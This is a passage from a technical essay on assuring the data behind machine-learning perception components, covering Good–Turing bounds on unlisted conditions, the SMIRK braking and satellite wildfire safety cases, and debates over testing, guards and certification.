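The team can estimate u from recordings of ordinary driving that it chose without reference to its list. Reviewers describe the conditions in each encounter and count the encounters that the list does not cover. The share of uncovered encounters is the estimate, but it doesn't account for any conditions that did not appear in the recordings.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the remainder while working on the Enigma cipher. If N₁ is the number of conditions that appear exactly once among N observations, the estimated probability that the next observation shows a condition not yet seen is

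G = N₁ / N.

If many conditions have turned up only once, many more have probably not turned up at all. Suppose reviewers describe 10,000 encounters and 100 conditions appear exactly once. Then G is 1%. If the team adds every condition it saw to its list and tests them all, 1% is an estimate of u.

An estimate is not an upper bound, though. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018), which uses the method to predict how often an optimisation problem will need a new kind of solution, gives a bound that holds with confidence 1 − β:

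P(new condition) ≤ G + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/β) / N).

With 10,000 encounters and 95% confidence, the second term is about 9 percentage points, so the bound on u is 10%. Reducing that term to one percentage point would take about 850,000 encounters. The bound is conservative because it must hold however common each condition is.

The method also assumes that the encounters are independent and come from the same mix of conditions that the car will meet after release. Counting frames instead of encounters would break the independence assumption. A hand-held sign filmed once would appear in 170 frames, so it would not count as a condition seen only once, and G would be too low. The mix of conditions can also change, since last year's recordings cannot include a sign design that the authorities introduce next year.

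G depends on how finely reviewers describe what they see, much as a coverage claim depends on its bins. It would be 100% if they described every scene in enough detail to make it unique, and zero if they wrote only "stop sign" each time. Neither value would help assess the detector. The reviewers need categories that separate the conditions in which the detector behaves differently, but they may not know those conditions in advance.

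*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing estimation to the deployment of ML systems and makes the same point about defining the operating states. It also adds a minimum count, and so estimates the share of operation in states with too little data as well as in states with none. This suits the bound better, because a condition the team has seen once is on the list but still lacks a useful pᵢ. The team could set the threshold at 59 samples and count any condition with fewer as untested.

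Another approach is to first decide how often a car may encounter conditions outside an expected range. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) sets this limit per hour of driving, then looks for a range of scenario parameters that the car will leave no more often than that. For example, a team could use it to choose the range of speeds at which another car might cut in. The method begins by identifying the kinds of scenario in the ODD, so it can account for an unusually fast cut-in but not for a kind of scenario that nobody identified.

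### Use outside the intended scope

Drivers may also use the detector where its developers never meant it to work. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, include this in their calculation. If p_test is the upper bound from tests within the intended scope and p_OOS is the probability of use outside it, then

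P(failure) ≤ p_test (1 − p_OOS) + p_OOS.

This is the earlier bound with the unlisted share, using a single cell for everything in scope. Here too, the failure rate outside the scope is set to 1, because nobody can draw a representative test sample from everything outside it.

Their example is a stop sign detector for public roads in Germany. Its failure rate must not exceed 0.002, and they want 99.99% confidence. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, the detector has to miss fewer than 149. They then suppose that 0.05% of use is out of scope, for instance because a car has crossed into France or the signs have changed. Next they add a monitor that catches at least 30% of the detector's failures, and finally a GPS check that almost always notices when the car has left Germany:

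| What the calculation includes | Highest failure rate allowed in tests | The same, if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Out-of-scope use and a monitor | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Out-of-scope use, a monitor and a GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Label errors alone reduce the permitted misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a failure. This assumption is severe, but labellers and detectors do tend to miss the same objects. If out-of-scope use is also counted, a rough calculation suggests that the detector may miss only about 25 signs in 100,000.

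Kläs and colleagues want experts to estimate p_OOS pessimistically, using data such as where the fleet has driven, because they think a team usually cannot derive it from statistics alone. They also let the probability grow over time. They recommend software that flags unfamiliar images but would not yet credit it in the calculation, because its success rate on unfamiliar images in general is unknown. By contrast, engineers can measure how often the GPS check recognises a border.

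Their p_OOS is only part of u because it excludes in-scope cases such as a hand-held sign on a German road. They can leave these cases out because they assume that the test images represent German roads, including hand-held signs. A team that selected its test images from an attribute list cannot make that assumption, so it must add the share of in-scope cases missing from the list to p_OOS.

### Reliability models built from cells

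Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, calculate the probability of misclassifying a random input as

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the failure rate there. Their cells are tiny regions of similar inputs instead of named conditions such as rain, and the cells cover the whole input space. That appears to remove the unlisted share.

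In their running example, a model classifies points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. A plain average over the cells gives a failure rate of 0.298%. Weighting the cells by how often points fall in them raises it to 0.489%, because the points are densest near the boundary between the classes, where the model makes most of its mistakes. The upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.490%.

The model's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.80%, well over three times that bound. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the model's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. Another possible cause is that they take the model's own majority answer as correct in empty cells, which contain no labelled points, so an empty cell in which the model is always wrong counts as having no failures. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if such cells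 exist. The narrow gap between 0.489% and 0.490% reflects only the uncertainty that the calculation includes.

With images, there are far too many cells to examine. Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers, estimate how common it is, and test small variations of a random sample of the images they have. The result covers only the neighbourhoods of collected images. A scene unlike any of them has no weight in the sum, so the result leaves out the unlisted share.

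A method from August 2026 uses named conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give a detector a separate subjective-logic opinion for each situation, such as fog at dawn, and combine the opinions according to how often each situation occurs. They tested it on a YOLOv12 detector and 10,000 road images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
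| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

Combining the separate rates for each situation gives the same overall rate as pooling the data, 65.3%, but about 21 times the uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each one occurs. An engineer can find the problem in fog only by looking at the separate rates, because the 22 people in fog are just 0.09% of the total, too few to show up in either overall figure.

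If the detector really found 65% of people in fog, the chance of it finding five or fewer out of 22 would be below one in 10,000. That calculation assumes 22 independent trials, but the people may have stood together in a few images. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night.

CUBICS also assumes that its situations are exhaustive, which amounts to setting u to zero. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that all scenario-based approaches share it. A team could add an "anything else" situation with a failure rate of 1 and a share estimated from field recordings, so that a less complete list of situations would give a worse overall result.

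### When the data claim itself may be wrong

The bounds so far depend on claims that could be false, for instance that the test images are independent or that the estimate of u is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest including this possibility with a formula they take from the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance on software in nuclear plants:

R = P_ok R_ok + (1 − P_ok) R_not-ok.

Here P_ok is the confidence that the safety argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_not-ok is the risk if it is not. The source gives no worked example. Suppose the stop sign team calculates a failure rate of 0.1% per encounter, and its engineers think the rate could be 5% if the claim about the verification data is wrong. For simplicity, suppose also that the rest of the argument is certain.

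| Confidence in the data claim | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.15% |
| 95% | 0.35% |
| 90% | 0.59% |
| 60% | 2.06% |

At 90% confidence in the data claim, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the claim is false. Halving the calculated rate of 0.1% would reduce the total only from 0.59% to 0.55%, whereas raising confidence in the claim to 95% would reduce it to 0.35%. To keep the total below 0.2%, the team needs about 98% confidence, or 99.9% if it assumes that the detector always fails when the claim is false.

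If the team has already added u for unlisted conditions, P_ok should cover only the chance that its figure for u is wrong. Otherwise the team counts the same doubt twice. The combined rate of 0.59% is also an average of two cases, and the difference between them matters to a regulator. The data claim is either true or false for every car at once, so there is a 90% chance that the whole fleet fails in 0.1% of encounters and a 10% chance that it fails in 5%.

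The team can also reduce R_not-ok with evidence that does not depend on the doubtful claim. Suppose a safety driver supervises the car on randomly chosen ordinary trips, and the detector passes 299 independent encounters without a failure. This supports a failure rate below 1% whether or not the attribute list is complete. Lowering R_not-ok from 5% to 1% reduces the combined rate at 90% confidence from 0.59% to 0.19%. The improvement is approximate because the calculation treats the 95% bound as certain, but 299 encounters are far fewer than the 101,952 samples needed to test every cell.

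## What published safety cases rely on, and the dispute over data evidence

A random sample of ordinary trips can bound a detector's failure rate even if the attribute list is incomplete, so a claim that the data are complete may add little to a safety case. One way to check is to remove the claim from a published case and see what still supports safety. AMLAS makes a single claim covering both development and verification data, so it helps to do this separately for each.

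### SMIRK, an emergency braking system

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the ML component of SMIRK, a system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

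When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks the detection before the car brakes. The cage combines handwritten rules, such as one stating that pedestrians do not fly, with an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects images unlike its training data. The cage is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for objects such as traffic cones. Such braking can be fatal because the driver cannot counteract it.

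The ODD is narrow, covering only a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the case has seven completeness requirements for the data. Among other things, the data must cover the complete range of environmental factors in the ODD, all types of pedestrian, every pace from standing still to 15 km/h and all distances from 10 to 100 metres. Borg and colleagues adapted many of their requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020), an earlier demonstration of parts of the York method. They replaced the word "sufficient" in the original completeness requirements to make them more specific.

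Without the word "sufficient", the requirements come close to absolute completeness. That is less unreasonable in a simulator than on a road, because the team can list every kind of person who could appear. The simulator's catalogue had eight suitable figures. The team scripted 616 scenarios for each, 4,928 in total, and added 100 with shapes such as cones and cubes.

The data still had gaps. The scripted pedestrians move at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, so none of them stands still. As evidence that the data covered every pace, the team cited the variety of shapes among the bounding boxes, which indicates moving arms and legs. That check could not reveal that standing pedestrians were missing. (Later system tests included three stationary pedestrians, and SMIRK braked for all of them.)

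The other gap came from how the team divided the pedestrian figures among the three data sets. To keep the sets distinct, it put two men and a woman in the development data, another man and woman in the internal test data, and a woman, a child and a road worker in the verification data. The three sets together therefore include all types of pedestrian, but the team trained the networks on only three adults.

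The pedestrian detector coped well with this. Even with the cage switched on, the system missed only 0.6% of the images of children within 80 metres. The cage did much worse with the road worker:

| Figure in the verification images | Images missed without the cage | Images missed with the cage |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 |

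Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, even for children, whom they called the most troublesome group. But 4,035 of the 4,329 missed images of children show a child more than 80 metres away, a distance they count as outside the ODD. All the additional misses caused by the cage were within 50 metres, where the requirement allows a miss rate of up to 7%. The overall rate in that range was 3.2%, but the published figures imply a rate between 8% and 9% for the road worker alone, which is over the limit.

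This probably happened because the anomaly detector's training data included no one dressed like a road worker. The consequences could be serious, because once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in later frames. But SMIRK braked in all four of the main system tests with the road worker, so it is unclear how often these rejections would prevent braking. The log of known errors includes distant children, partly visible pedestrians and the anomaly detector's poor performance at close range, but not the road worker.

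The SMIRK safety case would still have a lot of evidence without its claim about the development data. Engineers who had no part in developing the model tested it on 208,884 verification images. The full system braked in all 25 of the main system tests with pedestrians, although it hit two who started only 15 and 20 metres away. It never braked for an object that was not a pedestrian. The driver remains in control and can brake if SMIRK does not.

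Deleting the claim about the verification data weakens the safety case much more. The 208,884 images show three people and two geometric shapes in one kind of landscape and weather, so they support safety only if those subjects and conditions represent the whole ODD. The 25 system tests cover every pair of values, but not all 2,430 possible combinations. Even if the tests had been a random sample, 25 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 11%.

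### A wildfire detector in orbit

In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) applied AMLAS to a network that would run on eight small satellites. The network marks burning areas in each image and sends a short text alert to the ground, which takes far less time than sending the image. The two hazards are missing a fire and sending firefighters to one that does not exist. The first deployment they considered was in Oregon.

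Under the completeness requirement, the data must cover combinations of six features. Excluding values that do not apply, such as night and open sea, there are five types of land, three fire sizes, two intensities, five levels of cloud, three times of day and four seasons, which makes 1,800 combinations. The published evaluation describes the variety of land, cloud, fire size and season in the development and internal test data, but gives no counts for combinations and does not mention time of day.

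Time of day is probably a real gap. The images came from the Landsat 8 satellite, which crosses the equator at about 10 a.m. local time on its daytime passes and photographs a given place at nearly the same hour each time. The three listed periods are 7 to 9 a.m., noon to 2 p.m. and 4 to 6 p.m., so more images from the same satellite would not fill those cells.

The paper acknowledges other gaps. The labelled images all came from South America in 2018, so the team added unlabelled images of Oregon for internal testing. An automatic rule produced the labels, and it could mistake intense heat in a city for a fire. The team compared some labels with the images by eye and accepted a small level of error because it is common in large data sets. That reason doesn't show whether the errors matter. If the test labels contain the same mistakes, a model that reports a hot factory as a fire will score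 well.

The limit on false alarms may also be too lax. It allows 52 a month, which is the average for an existing NASA service that covers the whole United States and detects about 5,000 fires a month. If Oregon had 250 fires a month and the new system found 95% of them, 52 false alarms would make up about 18% of its alerts, compared with about 1% for the existing service. A system trained on data that is sufficient for this requirement could still raise so many false alarms that firefighters learn to ignore it.

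The main argument would remain intact without the claim about the development data because, as in AMLAS generally, the claim that the model meets its requirements depends on verification. Outside the ML component, firefighters may be able to check an alert against observations from the ground. This helps with false alarms but not with missed fires, which produce no alert to check. Operators can later compare the satellites' results with other sources and update the model, but this helps only with future fires.

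More recent projects also put safeguards around the ML component. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) combines AMLAS with health monitoring, watchdogs and fault-tolerant operation for naval camera systems, and requires stricter assurance as human involvement decreases. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) discusses a driverless regional train, where obstacle detection has to replace a driver watching the track. Unlike SMIRK, the train would have no driver to rely on after the deletion test, so its safety case needs much stronger evidence from tests or other safeguards.

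### The case for examining the data

The York researchers treat the data argument as a source of confidence within a larger case. Their best reason for keeping it is that tests only sample a model's behaviour, and a team that knows what is in the data can predict where untested failures are likely.

The test results show, for example, that the cage rejects the road worker too often. The record of the development data shows that the anomaly detector was trained on three adults in ordinary clothes, which suggests that it may also reject cyclists in bright jackets or people in costume. An engineer with only the test results could fix the problem for road workers and miss the other cases.

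This is a stronger reason to know what the data contain than to declare them complete. SMIRK's list of figures and scenarios would be just as useful if the safety case had included the sentence "The development data contain no children, road workers or stationary pedestrians."

### The case for simpler guards

Bloomfield and Rushby would put less trust in the ML component because engineers cannot fully understand a large neural network. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they recommend surrounding the component with simpler systems that can prevent dangerous behaviour, and they doubt that anyone can show training data to be "sufficient". In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they summarise the aim as "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

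A simple guard can make most claims about the data unnecessary. For example, if a conventional speed limiter keeps a delivery robot below walking pace, its developers don't need to know which images its camera network was trained on to show that a collision would do little harm.

Guards are much harder to build when they have to recognise their surroundings. A self-driving car needs a model of the world to decide whether an action is safe, and a neural network usually builds that model from sensor data. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, hold that the accuracy of such a model cannot be assured. They would use diverse systems and several layers of defence to reduce the trust placed in perception, but some trust is still needed.

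SMIRK's cage, for example, can stop the car from braking for a false alarm, but it cannot make the car brake for a pedestrian the detector missed. A simpler guard that braked for everything the radar finds on a collision course would catch the missed pedestrian, but it would also brake for the false alarms that the camera network is there to rule out. The anomaly detector is also a guard, but it is learned from data, and its failure with the road worker probably came from a gap in its training data.

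The same problem can affect a guard that keeps a car inside its ODD. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. A perception system checks the lane markings and road layout before the feature turns on. If the system wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go of the wheel when they need to steer. Abbaspour and colleagues identify a hidden learning problem in the perception system as one possible cause, and call for different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is within its ODD. Without such a check, a safety case that relies on this guard also needs evidence about the guard's data.

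In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) still require evidence that any list remaining in the argument is complete. Their position on lists is therefore stricter than York's, but they try to reduce the number of lists an argument needs.

### The case for testing and field evidence

Other engineers give most weight to how the finished system performs. A detector that rarely fails on representative roads is safer than one that often fails, whatever data each was trained on. The deletion test on SMIRK and the wildfire system supports this view because both safety arguments depend mainly on verification.

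ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, gives testing a similar role. Developers first choose a criterion for acceptable risk, for example that the new system is at least as safe overall as what it replaces. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers then divide this criterion into measurable targets for each class of scenario and show with stated statistical confidence that the system meets them in simulation, on a test track or on the road.

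The main obstacle to showing safety from driving data is that serious accidents are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one. A developer that retrains the model has to start again or argue that the old results still apply. Testing by class of scenario needs fewer miles, but it depends on having a list of classes and knowing how often each occurs.

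Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, would use field evidence to test the safety case. Under UL 4600, developers define safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

A team could use an indicator to test a data claim. Suppose its safety case assumes that at most 1% of encounters involve conditions missing from its list, and reviewers find 20 such encounters in a random sample of 1,000. If the assumption were true, they would find 20 or more at most about 0.3% of the time, so the team should reopen the safety case. An indicator like this is more useful than a general promise to monitor because the team decides in advance which result would count against the claim.

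There is still no settled method for combining these kinds of evidence. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, from Bosch and York, noted early on that engineers had not agreed how to demonstrate an ML component's performance in an assurance case. Later published cases offer worked examples but do not show that cases built this way predict accidents.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson objects that people who write safety cases look for evidence of safety. Her objection applies especially to data arguments, because the writer chooses the attributes and the size of the cells, explains each gap and may interpret unclear results favourably.

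The treatment of the road worker could be an example of such bias, but it could also be an ordinary oversight. Borg and colleagues noticed slightly lower accuracy for children, analysed those results in detail and showed that they met the requirements. They published the road worker's results in the same table, as the results for men, but did not analyse them by distance.

Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the system requirements individually before they met. The inspection added two robustness requirements, one of which was to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. The team also used the overlap between the individual findings to estimate how much work remained. Although the review had added the pedestrian requirement, the team missed evidence in the test results that the system did not meet it.

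*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats such blind spots as inevitable when developers assess their own systems, and recommends bringing in outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. To challenge a data argument, they would need the results for each group and a list of what each data set contains, as well as the written conclusions.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that the problem is visible because SMIRK's developers published the code, the data and the results for each group, which lets anyone check their reasoning. A bare statement that the system had passed its tests would have hidden the problem with the road worker. This is a good argument for publishing the evidence, but it does not show that developers who keep their safety cases confidential will find such problems themselves.

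### Models trained on data that nobody can inspect

SMIRK's developers trained their pedestrian detector from scratch, so they knew every image behind it. Many teams instead start from a network that another company trained, as in the BSI stop sign example. If the supplier does not release its data, the three weaker claims fare differently:

| Claim | Data behind the pretrained model | Data the team adds |
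|---|---|---|
| The data are sufficient for the requirements | The team can show that it built a good model from the supplied one, but cannot check the data against requirements | The team can check them directly |
| The data cover a written list | The team cannot count the samples, and has only the supplier's word | The team can count them |
| The remaining gaps are known and tolerable | The team can record that it does not know the gaps, but cannot list them | The team can list and assess them |

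For the third claim, the team would have to argue that the safety case does not depend on what the hidden data contain. A simple guard or tests on representative roads could support that argument. A lack of known problems with the supplier's data would not support it, because only the supplier can look for them.

Leakage is harder to rule out because the team cannot compare its verification images with the supplier's training images. The team can avoid exact copies by recording its verification images after the supplier released the model, in places unlikely to appear in public driving data.

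A detector trained from scratch can still depend on hidden data. In their work on data sets, Abbaspour and colleagues describe labelling platforms that use general models such as SAM 2 to outline objects, and video-generating models such as Sora 2 and NVIDIA Cosmos used as learned simulators. If SAM 2 often misses people in wheelchairs, the labels may omit them too. A safety case should therefore list the models that produced labels or synthetic scenes, as well as any that supplied the detector's starting weights.

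One possible solution is for suppliers to provide their own safety cases. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how a manufacturer can build its case from those of its suppliers. Each component could come with a digital file that links its safety argument to its hazard analysis, design and models of how errors spread. A model supplier could use such a file to report coverage counts and known gaps without releasing the images. The manufacturer would still need to check that the supplier's intended use matches its own, but a general-purpose vision model may not have a specific one.

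Without such a file, the model resembles what engineers call software of uncertain pedigree, whose development history they cannot establish. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach suits such a model because it relies on limiting what the component can do. If no adequate guard is possible, the team can still test the finished system extensively but has little basis for predicting failures outside the tests.

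### What assessors accept

ISO writes standards but leaves the certification of products and companies to separate bodies. What a certificate shows about data depends on its scope. A certificate for a company's development process would mean that the assessor found suitable procedures for writing data requirements and analysing gaps, but not that the assessor had examined the data for a particular detector. Even a product certificate would support a completeness claim only relative to the list and the ODD that the assessor reviewed.

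Some AI components may never receive that scrutiny. ISO 26262 rates hazards by severity, exposure and how easily someone can control the situation. The lowest rating, QM (quality management), means ordinary quality procedures are enough. Abbaspour and colleagues report that companies often exclude QM components from rigorous safety evaluation. The hands-off feature was rated QM for unintended activation because the driver remains responsible, but a second analysis under ISO 21448 found that the same event could cause severe injuries. The researchers want AI components to undergo the ISO 21448 analysis whatever their rating.

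Outsiders rarely learn which data evidence an assessor accepted. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were highly reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability, even for a system confined to a simulator. To keep the project going, the researchers removed most of the information about which partner had done what. The partners inspected the safety case and academics peer-reviewed it, but neither review is equivalent to a regulator's approval to put a car on the road.

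A buyer who receives a certificate should therefore ask for the assessment report behind it. The report should state which data sets the assessor examined, whether anyone outside the development team reviewed the attribute list, and which gaps the assessor accepted and why. If it covers only procedures, the buyer still needs evidence about the data and the finished model.
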